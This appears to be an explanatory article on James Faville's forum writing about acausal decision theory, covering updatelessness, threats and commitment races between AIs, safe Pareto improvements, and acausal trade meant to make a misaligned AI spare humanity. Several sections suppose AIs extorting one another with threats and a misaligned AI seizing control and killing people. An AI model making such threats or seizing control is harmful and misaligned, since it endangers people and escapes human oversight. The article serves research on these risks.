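# James Faville on acausal decision theory and AI systems

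## Who is James Faville, and what is acausal decision theory?

James Faville is an independent researcher on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They were previously a summer research fellow and then a community associate at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches these risks. They also took part in SERI MATS 4.1, one round of a training programme for AI alignment researchers, where their stream covered "multipolar" scenarios, in which several powerful AI systems interact.

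Faville's listed interests include the study of acausal interactions. Decision theorists ask how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants, and the usual answer is to consider what each option would cause. An acausal decision theory also considers non-causal links between decisions. For example, two agents that reason alike will tend to choose alike, even when neither can affect the other. Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent should take this into account when it chooses, and people who work on AI have taken up the question because software can be copied.

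Faville's public writing on the subject consists of one question post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and scattered comments under other people's posts, all under the username JamesFaville. The comments discuss threats between AI systems, trade between agents who can never meet, and what an AI's decision theory might change if humanity fails to align it. Most of them answer a particular person's claim and take for granted theory that the forum's readers already know.

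### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. For example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Now suppose one player is a near-copy of the other, and they reason so similarly that their choices match with probability p.

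Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Its choice has no effect on the copy, so the agent treats the copy's chance of cooperating as a fixed number q. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + q more, which is positive for every q. A CDT agent always defects, even against a perfect copy, and the two get 1 each.

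An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the best expected outcome, treating its own choice as evidence about what others choose. If the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. The agent cooperates when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p must exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third approach, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Against an exact copy, it gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Against a near-copy, its choice depends on where the resemblance comes from. Suppose the other player runs the same procedure with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Cooperating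 then has the higher expected payoff when r is above 3/7. At r = 3/7, the players' choices match 5/7 of the time, which is also EDT's threshold. EDT and FDT agree if all the correlation comes from shared reasoning.

They can come apart when it has another source. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which sets out a forerunner of FDT, gives the example of a gene that makes people both chew gum and die of throat abscesses. Gum itself protects: among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die against 99% of abstainers, and without it the figures are 8% and 11%. Deciding to chew is still bad news, since it suggests that one has the gene, so a simple EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent chews, and so does an agent of the kind Yudkowsky favours, because no decision procedure reaches back to alter a gene. (Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has already noticed its own craving learns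 nothing further from giving in to it.)

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the differences in notation. U is utility, D is the decision and Obs is what the agent has observed.

- An EDT agent maximises E[U | D = d, Obs]. It conditions on the act as it would on any other piece of evidence.
- A CDT agent maximises E[U | do(D = d), Obs], where "do" stands for setting the act from outside, which cuts its ties to anything that came before.
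- An FDT agent maximises E[U | do(policy)], where the policy is the whole rule from observations to acts, and setting it changes every place where the same rule operates.

The last formula is seriously difficult to apply because an agent must know how the world would differ if a piece of reasoning had a different output. For a fixed program, that is a question about a logical impossibility. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would find this out, even in principle. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection. He argued that there is often no fact of the matter about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, since one can map physical states to computational ones in many ways. EDT avoids both problems because it needs only ordinary correlations.

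The question rarely matters for people because we seldom meet exact copies of ourselves, but AI systems might meet theirs often. Anyone who has a system's source code or weights can duplicate or inspect them, so MacDermott and colleagues think such systems could face situations that now look like philosophers' puzzles.

### Deciding before learning

The formula for FDT also leaves out Obs, the agent's observations. This omission reflects a separate idea, updatelessness, which much of Faville's writing depends on. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation, whereas an updateful agent re-optimises after learning it.

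The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging, a case Faville mentions in passing in a comment on trade. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays out $10,000, but only to someone it predicts would have handed over the $100 on tails. When the coin lands tails, an updateful agent refuses to pay, since paying now gets it nothing. An updateless agent pays because, judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing is worth zero.

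It can respond in any way to what it sees, including the tails, but it scores each response by how well the whole policy would have done from the start.

An agent can get the same benefit by committing to a choice in advance. Yudkowsky points out that all the theories endorse precommitment when it is available early enough. MacDermott and colleagues describe a case with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor, right 99% of the time, expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Updateful CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, and average $11,000. If they could have committed beforehand to leaving the $1,000 when they saw the million, they would have averaged $990,010, and both would have paid for the chance. The updateless agent acts as though it had made that commitment. Updatelessness alone does not produce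 cooperation with copies. An updateless CDT agent still defects against its twin because its policy has no physical influence on the twin's.

MacAskill thinks this is a mistake about what a theory of rational action is for. He holds that when an agent knows for certain what each option will yield, it should take the better one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. In his example, an agent must choose between Left, a box with a bomb in plain view, and Right, an empty box that costs $100 to take. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death, because taking Left saves it $100 in nearly every case where it faces such a choice.

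Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on the critique, accepted that verdict and denied that it was bizarre. He argued that the agent took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and lost, and that complaining afterwards is like a gambler complaining about the dice. Demski and MacAskill are partly answering different questions. MacAskill grants that it may be best to *be* the sort of agent who cooperates or keeps promises, but says that a causal theorist can recommend that disposition while still calling the particular act irrational. The disposition is what matters to someone designing an AI, and on that question the two men disagree less, though MacAskill expects the best procedure to be far messier than any of the named theories.

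Demski says updateless choice is optimal "in a straightforward sense" when a single agent faces chance and a predictor, but he does not claim this when several agents choose policies against one another.

### Faville's question about names

Faville's one post on the subject, *How should I talk about optimal but not subgame-optimal play?*, concerns a game with two agents. Faville asks for concise terms to distinguish payoff-maximising players who can stick to a strategy that stops being in their interest partway through a game from those who cannot.

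They define a subgame as what remains of a game from some point onward, and call a strategy subgame-optimal if it is still the best one available from every such point. A player limited to subgame-optimal strategies does whatever maximises expected payoff from the current step onward, whereas a player without that limit can choose the strategy that maximised expected payoff at the outset and follow it throughout.

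The example is an ultimatum game. A proposer offers a division of some sum, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the sum is $100 and is divided in whole dollars. A responder who re-optimises after seeing the offer will accept $1, since $1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $99. But if the responder has a known policy of rejecting any division that leaves the proposer more than $1, a proposer who can only play subgame-optimally does best to offer $99. In Faville's version, the responder can push the proposer's share arbitrarily close to zero.

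The policy works because the responder would actually reject a poor offer, even at a loss to themselves. A responder who reconsiders after receiving a poor offer will accept it, because rejecting it would leave them worse off. The proposer knows this, so the threat of refusal doesn't deter poor offers. Faville concludes that updateless agents don't have this problem, but updateful agents do unless they have a commitment device or care about something besides their payoff.

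Faville was dissatisfied with the existing labels because of that "unless". The labels contrasted what an agent following updateless decision theory would do with what a CDT agent would do. But a CDT agent with a commitment device also rejects poor offers. Naming the behaviour after one decision theory obscures the fact that any agent able to bind itself, by whatever means, can behave this way.

Faville spends most of the post weighing alternative terms. "Ex ante" versus "ex post" rationality has the advantage that scholars already use it. Faville cites Posner (1997), who classified retaliation in a one-off encounter as rational ex ante and irrational ex post. But "ex post" can also suggest what a player should have done with perfect information, so Faville leans towards "ex interim" for the later standpoint. "Subgame-suboptimal" is precise but sounds like a criticism, which Faville did not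 intend. They like "episodic" versus "serial" rationality but worry that readers would think of one-shot and repeated games. They rule out "myopic" because it already has other uses. They also consider "sequential rationality", the game theorists' term for choosing optimally at each point given what one knows there, and "action" versus "policy" optimisation.

The post received one answer, from a user called Dagon, who asked for "a few VERY CONCRETE examples". Dagon could not tell whether Faville meant games whose parts affect one another, so that an early sacrifice leads to a later gain, or cases that depend on prediction and on "who goes first, logically". Dagon also objected to the words "proposer" and "responder", because once prediction and precommitment are involved, the order of events no longer matches the order of decisions.

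The ultimatum game settles the first doubt because it is played only once, so rejecting an offer earns nothing later. The complaint about order has more merit. Faville's responder moves second but fixes a policy first, and all of the responder's advantage comes from doing so. That advantage also depends on a condition Faville states openly, that the proposer is confined to subgame-optimal play. If the proposer could also commit to offering only $1, the two policies would conflict and both players would get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* quotes a general statement of the incentive to commit first from a CLR text: each side has reason to settle its demand before learning the other's, because waiting forfeits the chance to influence the bargain.

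The vocabulary is still unsettled. In his comments on MacAskill, Demski describes updateless decision theory as dropping the requirement of "subgame-optimality", which is Faville's own term. A LessWrong post of July 2026 proposes renaming the forum's whole approach "commitment theory".

### Voting, simpler universes and consciousness

The JamesFaville account's older comments include two brief remarks on acausal reasoning. In one, Faville says they think functional decision theory was their main reason for voting the last time they did. They do not spell out the argument. The usual version is that a single vote almost never decides an election, but a person who reasons their way to voting is in effect deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. The strength of this argument depends on how many such people there are, and few voters use a decision theory to decide whether to vote. The argument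 is also stronger for someone who counts only their own lost hour than for an impartial agent, who would have to count the hour lost by each of those people.

Faville's other remark comes from a discussion of whether humanity might gain influence beyond its own universe. They worried that reasoning about agents in simpler universes who could trade acausally with us would "turn out to be totally intractable", but they were unsure enough of this to call the idea worth investigating. They were also not convinced of the idea's premise, the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a physical reality.

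In a longer comment, Faville discusses consciousness. A predictor may work by running a copy of an agent's reasoning, and some people say they can ignore this copy because they know they are conscious and the copy, by assumption, is not. Faville accepts this as a choice about whom to identify with. Someone who cares only about themselves as a conscious "experiencer" can disregard the copies. But from an impartial standpoint, what matters is how one's cognition influences the world, and it does so through every instance, conscious or not. The cognition also has no direct access to whether it is conscious, so it cannot give one output when it is and another when it isn't. A nonconscious copy running the same reasoning would also conclude that it was conscious, and would choose accordingly.

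A commenter on MacAskill's critique drew a similar distinction. They noted that updateless decision theory ranks whole histories of the world, which don't mark which agent is "me". The theory therefore makes an agent altruistic towards its copies, and cannot represent someone who wants only *this* instance to do well.

Faville's argument applies only if the copy runs the same cognition. A predictor who goes by someone's nationality, as in one of MacAskill's examples, doesn't run that person's cognition, so there is no second instance of it to count. Faville does find one way for consciousness to matter even when a copy lacks it. If a simulator sets out to replicate the behaviour of a conscious being, who need not exist, then consciousness helps explain why the replica talks about its experience, because it is the reason the simulator chose to reproduce that behaviour.

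## Would updateless AI systems be safe from threats?

The responder in Faville's ultimatum game could take almost the whole sum because the proposer could not commit in advance. Faville discusses this condition again in a comment on *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, a LessWrong post by Mikhail Samin. Samin argues that smart agents will probably not threaten one another, because the target can make threats unprofitable by how it responds. "It's never a good idea to threaten an LDT agent," Samin writes. LDT stands for logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and updateless decision theory.

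### Giving in without rewarding threats

Samin takes the method from *planecrash*, a work of web fiction in which Yudkowsky describes children learning to play the ultimatum game. Suppose there is $10 to divide and a fair split is $5 each. A responder who rejects every offer below $5 gives the proposer no reason to be greedy, but both get nothing if the proposer makes an honest mistake about what is fair. Yudkowsky's responder sometimes accepts low offers. If the proposer keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer averages just under $5 and would have done better to offer a fair split. If the proposer keeps $9, the responder accepts just under 5/9 of the time, and the proposer again averages just under $5. (Yudkowsky lowers the probability slightly further as offers get worse, so that a very greedy proposer does worse than a mildly greedy one.)

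A reader of Samin's post had thought of a simpler rule, under which the responder accepts $4 out of $10 with probability 40%, $3 with probability 30%, and so on. This also makes a fair offer the proposer's best choice, but the players lose more money to rejections than they do under Yudkowsky's rule. His responder accepts the $4 offer about 83% of the time, which is as often as a responder can accept it without making it more profitable for the proposer than a fair offer.

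They lose more when they disagree about what is fair. If each sincerely believes they deserve $7, the responder will accept the proposer's offer of $3 just under 3/7 of the time, and more than half of their games will end with both getting nothing.

Samin applies the same method to threats. The agent works out what the other side would get from a fair outcome. If the other side demands more, the agent refuses just often enough that the other side averages less than that. Samin's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. They get 0 each if both swerve and −100 each if they crash. Samin treats tossing a coin to decide who swerves as the fair outcome, which is worth an average of 2 to each driver. If the other driver has committed to going straight,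 Samin's agent swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, which is less than 2. The agent averages about −4, whereas it would get −100 if it never swerved.

The agent responds this way whatever led to the demand and whoever committed first. Samin imagines an opponent that behaves like a stone with "Threat" written on it, going straight no matter what the agent does. The agent treats it like any other opponent. In the comments, Samin agrees that some apparent threats don't count as threats. For example, a bank may warn that it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage, but it would repossess the house for its own benefit anyway.

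### The symmetry objection

Faville replies that it is "definitely not clear" that updatelessness and Yudkowsky's solution prevent threats. Their argument depends on whether an agent's strategy varies with the other side's strategy. Faville calls strategies that do "dependent". For example, a target with a dependent strategy might refuse more often when the threatener accurately predicted its response before deciding whether to threaten, and less often when the threatener predicted poorly or not at all.

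Faville gives three examples of non-dependent strategies. A target might refuse all threats, or refuse them as often as Yudkowsky's solution prescribes, in both cases regardless of why the threatener made them. A threatener might make threats when the target would have an incentive to give in, regardless of the target's policy on refusing.

Refusing unconditionally helps a target only if it deters the threatener. A threatener who knows that the target will never give in gains nothing from a threat, so it doesn't make one. But the threatener can also decide to make the threat whatever the target's policy is. A target who knows this can only give in or suffer the harm, so it gives in. Faville concludes that both sides have the same incentive to use a non-dependent strategy, one that doesn't adapt to the other side's, so we can't infer from the target's incentive that threats won't happen.

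The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Faville. Both sides get 0 if there is no threat. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 20 and the threatener loses 2. The dependent target follows an all-or-nothing version of Faville's example. Each cell gives the target's payoff first.

| | Threatener predicts the target and threatens only if it would give in (dependent) | Threatener threatens regardless (non-dependent) |
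|---|---|---|
| Target refuses everyone (non-dependent) | 0, 0 | −20, −2 |
| Target refuses predictors but gives in to anyone who threatens regardless (dependent) | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |

If the target refuses everyone and the threatener predicts this, there is no threat, and neither would gain by switching strategy alone. Neither would gain by switching alone if the threatener threatens regardless and the target gives in, but this outcome comes at a loss to the target. If both use dependent strategies, there is no threat, but the threatener could gain 5 by ceasing to predict. One commenter on Samin's post raised this worry, saying agents have an incentive to make themselves look like stones. If both use non-dependent strategies, the threatener carries out the threat.

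Yudkowsky's solution doesn't remove that last possibility. If the target gives in with probability p, the threatener averages 5p − 2(1 − p), so threats are unprofitable only if p is below 2/7. If the target gives in 28% of the time, someone who threatens regardless averages −0.04, while the target averages −15.8. Samin's driver could yield 97% of the time because a crash was so bad for the other driver. When carrying out a threat does the threatener little harm, the target has to refuse much more often.

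Each side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to adapt. Suppose the target thinks the threatener will read and respond to its policy with probability s, and will otherwise threaten regardless. If the target refuses everyone, it loses 20(1 − s) on average. If it gives in to unconditional threats, it loses 5, because a threatener who reads that policy will threaten unconditionally. Refusing everyone is therefore better only if s is above 75%. A threatener needs much less confidence, since it gains on average by threatening regardless if there is more than a 2/7 chance that the target will give in. If the threatener lost 20 instead of 2 by carrying out the threat, it would need to be 80% sure.

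### What might break the symmetry

Faville accepts that something might favour the outcome without threats, and mentions cooperation between different targets, but does not explain how this would work. It might work if many potential targets reason alike, because a target who refuses could then expect the others to refuse too. Threatening would fail across the whole group, and each target would avoid many threats by accepting the risk from one. But threateners can also reason alike, and if they all threaten regardless, a target who refuses one of them does nothing to deter the rest.

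Reputation also matters for both the target and the threatener. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in encourages others to extort the same target, while carrying out a threat makes the threatener's later threats more credible. Its author expects a reputation for carrying out threats to hurt the threatener in most cases, but says this is far from clear.

Samin answers the worry about stones by saying that LDT agents would swerve for a natural boulder but not for an agent that had turned itself into one because it expected someone to swerve. This describes the target's policy in more detail but leaves open whether the threatener will respond to it. The target would also have to tell the two kinds of boulder apart.

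Faville cites a fuller discussion in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR. DiGiovanni considers a policy much like Yudkowsky's, in which an agent makes a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He says that this would solve bargaining if virtually every capable agent adopted it, but he sees no strong reason to expect that. Two AIs might endorse the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or what evidence they notice, which weakens the link between their choices. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent meets, so AIs with different histories might learn different habits.

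The policy would also work if the other agent chose its own policy in response. DiGiovanni questions whether we can be confident of that. The agent proposing the fair split refuses to adapt for fear of exploitation, and the other agent might refuse for the same reason. He does not expect very aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, but he argues that we can't be confident every AI will find the risk of conflict too high to make them.

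### Commitment races

Faville also cites Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a post Faville had commented on in draft. Soto considers a driver in Chicken who plans to see what the other does and go straight only if the other swerves. This plan avoids every crash, but anyone who learns of it can go straight and get their way. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before finding out what the other will do. They may even want to commit before thinking hard about the other driver, because thinking can reveal the same information. This rush to commit first is known as a commitment race.

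An updateless agent can do badly in such a race if its prior (the beliefs it started with) is wrong about the other driver. With Samin's payoffs, going straight looks better than swerving if the other driver seems more than about 95% likely to swerve. If two updateless agents each start out 97% confident that the other will swerve, both will go straight and crash, unless they see their choices as linked.

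Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he did not recognise updatelessness as "refusing to learn things or being terrified of information". On his account, an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because it responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it for learning, and that other agent should end up worse off for doing so.

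Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, but replied that it has to decide which facts its actions should depend on. Letting them depend on more facts helps it avoid crashes but gives other agents more ways to manipulate it. He argued that the right balance depends on the agent's prior, so updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

In 2026 research that bears on Yudkowsky's point about punishment, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, who bargain by submitting programs. Bob can look at Alice's program on a server before choosing his own. Alice has an incentive to make her program demand more if he looks, since looking suggests that he plans to adapt to her demands and will probably concede. She therefore expects to gain by punishing Bob for learning. Yudkowsky could answer that an updateless Bob would look without adapting, which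 would give Alice no reason to demand more. But Alice would have to be able to verify that Bob wouldn't adapt. And if she had also resolved not to adapt, they could still end up with incompatible demands.

The AIs could try adding an exit clause to their commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives the example of two AIs that each commit to demanding 60% of a resource unless the other turns out to have made an incompatible demand. But if an AI is known to have such a clause, the other has an incentive to demand more. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), he adds that an AI might stop receiving information about its rival's commitments, to show that those commitments can't influence it. He calls this risky because the rival might do the same.

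Another proposal concerns agents who commit before they have thought of everything relevant. *Open-minded updatelessness*, which also thanks Faville for comments, suggests that an agent who thinks of a new possibility should ask what prior it ought to have had, then follow the policy that is best under that prior. In the post's example, Alice plans to go straight because she expects a predictor to foresee this and swerve. When the predictor goes straight anyway, she considers for the first time that some predictors might do so whatever she does. If she thinks such predictors are common enough, she swerves. An ordinary predictor can exploit this by going straight on purpose to make her think of that possibility. DiGiovanni accepts that open-mindedness prevents careless commitments, but points out that two open-minded agents who ignore each other's demands are still playing Chicken.

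Faville suspects that Yudkowsky knows about the symmetry problem, and either thinks the factors against threats are very strong or trusts superintelligences to work out a solution. Soto disputes the second idea by comparing bargaining to Go. As a system becomes more capable, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing the copy, since smarter agents are better both at coordinating and at finding ways to take a larger share. Coordination might still improve faster, but Soto says that this needs a separate argument. Faville, too, is unconvinced that the case against threats is strong enough to make prevention unimportant, whether humanity's AIs would be making the threats or receiving them.

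### Limiting the harm when threats are carried out

Faville also mentions a post arguing that mutually transparent agents should be able to avoid most of the harm from executed threats, even if they can't avoid threats being made. This description fits the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024). A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), for people who have representatives bargain for them.

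The version in the 2024 post uses "renegotiation". Each agent's program makes the demands it would have made anyway. If these lead to conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes less destructive outcomes, and they accept one that both have proposed. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then compete for control without the device. Programs that read each other's code can renegotiate by ordinary causal means, so CDT agents could do it too.

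The two sides might disagree about which less destructive outcome to accept. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) therefore lets each agent propose a set of outcomes, which can depend on how the other agent chooses its set. The programs then pick an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The 2024 post argues that, under certain assumptions, each agent has its own reason to propose a set wide enough to guarantee everyone at least their least favourite efficient outcome, which is what they would get by conceding everything.

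In the illustrative threat game, the efficient outcomes are "no threat" and "target gives in". Across these two outcomes, the target's worse payoff is −5 and the threatener's is 0, so the guarantee would replace payoffs of −20 and −2 with ones at least as good as −5 and 0. The target could still lose as much as if it had given in. The method limits the harm from a failed negotiation but doesn't stop anyone from making threats.

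A surrogate goal is another safe Pareto improvement, and it applies more directly to threats. A developer gives an AI an additional goal, such as avoiding some otherwise harmless event, and makes the AI as willing to concede to threats against this goal as to threats against its original one. If the new goal is slightly easier to threaten, a threatener will prefer to target it, and carrying out the threat then leaves the original goal unharmed.

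These results rest on strong assumptions. The 2025 paper assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the fallback outcome unconditionally and so gives an aggressive opponent little to lose. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but he had not confirmed it formally by April 2026. A later 2026 post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, gives three reasons why an agent might opt out of a safe Pareto improvement: the improvement may encourage higher demands, opting out may signal aggressiveness, and the parties may disagree about which improvement to use.

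DiGiovanni thinks AIs are likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, to use safe Pareto improvements by default. He worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

He credits Faville and Lukas Finnveden with a further objection. An agent may fear that using detailed information about its opponent will make it exploitable, so it may rely on a crude signal, such as whether the opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. It might then refuse to use these improvements itself and bargain harder against agents that do.

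## Could acausal trade lead a misaligned AI to spare humanity?

An acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot interact. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other is doing the same in return. Faville's longest comment on decision theory concerns a trade in which an aligned AI, in a world where humanity succeeds, does something that misaligned AIs in other possible worlds want, in return for them leaving people alive there. The comment was part of a 2024 argument that began with a proposal about simulations.

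### Matolcsi's proposal

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines that people have built an aligned superintelligence and settled much of the universe. He suggests they then run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. In some of these, a misaligned AI takes over. The simulators give it ten real planets if it leaves the simulated people alone and binds itself to do so for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to test whether its world is real. If it harms people instead, it gets at most a server to run on.

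Now suppose a misaligned AI takes over the real world and cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. It wants as many paperclips as possible, the forum's usual example of a goal unrelated to people. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. So it does better on average by sparing humanity if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%.

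Matolcsi traces the idea back to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and considers it basically the same as acausal trade. The survivors give up more planets than they save. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for someone who only wants to maximise total welfare, but he would take it anyway because he doesn't want an AI to kill his friends and their children.

Some commenters doubted that survivors would keep such a promise once they were safe. One compared it to a child vowing to spend all their adult wealth on comic books and action figures, which the adult will not do. Matolcsi replied that the adult would usually honour the vow if it covered only one part in a hundred million of that wealth.

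### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was answering an earlier post by Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory gives a misaligned AI no reason to be nice to humanity. In the comments, Soares said that the simulations were unnecessary. He reasoned that an AI that cares about reality as a whole would consider the total number of paperclips, which doesn't depend on how many simulated copies of the AI there are. Others agreed that accurate predictions would be enough for a trade. Matolcsi kept the simulations because some AIs might take a simulation seriously but not a prediction.

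The remaining question was whether survivors could offer enough in trade. Each possible world has some weight in reality as a whole, called its measure, and resources offered from a world with little measure are worth little. Soares used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches. If humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, the branches where it succeeds have a measure of 2^-75, or about 2.6 × 10^-23. Even if survivors in those branches offered everything they own, they would struggle to get a single star in return for people in the other branches.

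Soares later explained that 2^-75 was the point at which survivors would no longer have enough to trade for a star, not his estimate of humanity's prospects. But he did guess that if Earth is doomed, saving it would now take more than 75 coincidences. Someone can believe this and still give humanity a 15% chance, because they can be unsure whether nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this was far too pessimistic. He reasoned that Soares presumably believes his own existence lowers the risk by at least one part in ten billion, or he would do other work. A single chance event before Soares's birth could have decided whether he existed, so one coincidence should be able to save at least one branch in ten billion, far more than 2^-75. Greenblatt admitted that the argument was messy, because it averages over worlds where Soares's work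 helps a lot and worlds where it hardly helps. The average could be high even if nothing would save the doomed worlds, which are the ones where humanity needs a trade.

Soares agreed that success becomes much easier to reach if history diverges from ours 50 years ago, since chance would then have produced different people. But survivors whose history split from ours that long ago would have many more doomed populations to save, and less attachment to ours. They would also have to outbid others who want something from the same AI. Soares thought it more likely that a misaligned AI would sell stored copies of human minds to aliens it met, who might want them for their own reasons.

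### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt suggested that other species might also give resources to an AI in return for sparing humanity. In Greenblatt's example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to AI, and the inhabitants of each would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that keeps control will give resources to the other planets' AIs in return for sparing their makers. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, so the chance of dying falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

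Humanity has signed no such agreement. Greenblatt argued that an updateless civilisation would act as if it had signed one, because it would have wanted the insurance before it knew how competent it was. Soares replied that competent civilisations can discover their competence by thinking a little longer, and then have no reason to join. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour in his throat who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he started smoking.

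Soares accepted that ignoring a fact can be worthwhile. Suppose someone offers an agent money to make a choice that doesn't depend on some distant digit of pi. The agent should accept if the money is worth more than what it could gain by using the digit. But he thought a civilisation's competence was too closely tied to its ability to reason for this to work, and an offer that is good only for people who don't think too hard about it deserves suspicion.

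He also expected alignment failures to be correlated across civilisations. If alignment is far too hard for humanity, it is probably too hard for most civilisations like ours, so few would survive to trade on behalf of the rest. Greenblatt thought that even in bad cases more than 0.1% of similar civilisations would keep control, and that this would be enough.

### Faville's reply

Faville first asks who is making the trade. Greenblatt and Soares sometimes wrote as though civilisations like present-day humanity would be agreeing to the insurance. But people can't make their decisions depend on what aliens decide, or rescue aliens. Faville says the trader is humanity's successor, probably an aligned AI, in the possible worlds where people solve alignment. Soares had said that competent civilisations would prefer partners who can see them. Faville replies that the aligned successor could see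 those civilisations, so the remaining difficulty is that the successor may not exist.

Faville therefore argues that trading with nonexistent agents is normal. A misaligned AI that spares people in a world with no aligned successor gets nothing back in that world. An updateless AI would spare them anyway, for the same reason it would pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging.

Faville grants that an agent looking for insurance may want partners who really exist, since it wants to ensure a tolerable outcome. But an agent that always wants more resources has two reasons to be less strict. Some agents who turn out not to exist would have been anxious to survive and would have offered very generous terms. A larger pool of partners also lets the agent choose the best deals. A partner must still offer enough to make up for the risk that it doesn't exist, but Faville expects that partners very often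 will.

Soares's point about competence still needs an answer, because the insurance only works if the trader ignores how competent its civilisation was. Faville accepts that people may be unable to separate their civilisation's competence from their own reasoning, but sees no reason why a successor AI would have this problem, since its thinking need not depend on how competent its makers were.

Faville divides that competence into physical facts about a civilisation's history, down to the arrangement of its atoms, and logical facts about what kind of AI a civilisation with that history is likely to build. Neither set of facts determines the outcome alone. Faville's trader takes account of all the physical facts up to some cut-off, which could be late enough to include people alive today. It doesn't take account of some of the logical facts needed to work out whether those people solve alignment.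 Faville compares this to leaving a digit of pi unknown.

A superintelligent AI could probably work out these logical facts easily, so it would have to choose not to let its decision depend on them. An updateless AI would do this if they were uncertain under its prior. But an AI that became updateless only after learning how hard alignment is would have that knowledge in its prior and might give an aligned successor almost no weight. Faville says trading partners would discount the successor's resources by their prior probability that people deploy it. The argument therefore depends on that prior.

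### What the offer is worth

The fractions in this illustration come from Soares's summary of Greenblatt's scheme. Suppose the aligned successor offers a misaligned AI one millionth of its resources, and wants one trillionth of the misaligned AI's resources spent on keeping people alive. Faville assumes, for simplicity, a 15% chance that the successor has all the measure of the branches we are in, and an 85% chance that it has none. (Faville writes that something closer to "the 85% number" is what matters. But 85% is the chance that the successor has no measure. A footnote by Faville gives the figure needed here, which is 15%.)

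| Weight given to the successor | Value of the offer to the misaligned AI | Cost of sparing people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | about 10^-12 |
| 2^-75 | about 2.6 × 10^-29 | about 10^-12 |

The misaligned AI breaks even at a weight of about one in a million. At a weight of 0.15, it expects to gain more than a hundred thousand times what it gives up. At 2^-75, the trade wouldn't be worth making even if the successor offered its whole universe. Whether humanity's chance is 15% or 1% therefore matters little, as long as the AI uses a probability judged before it learned the outcome.

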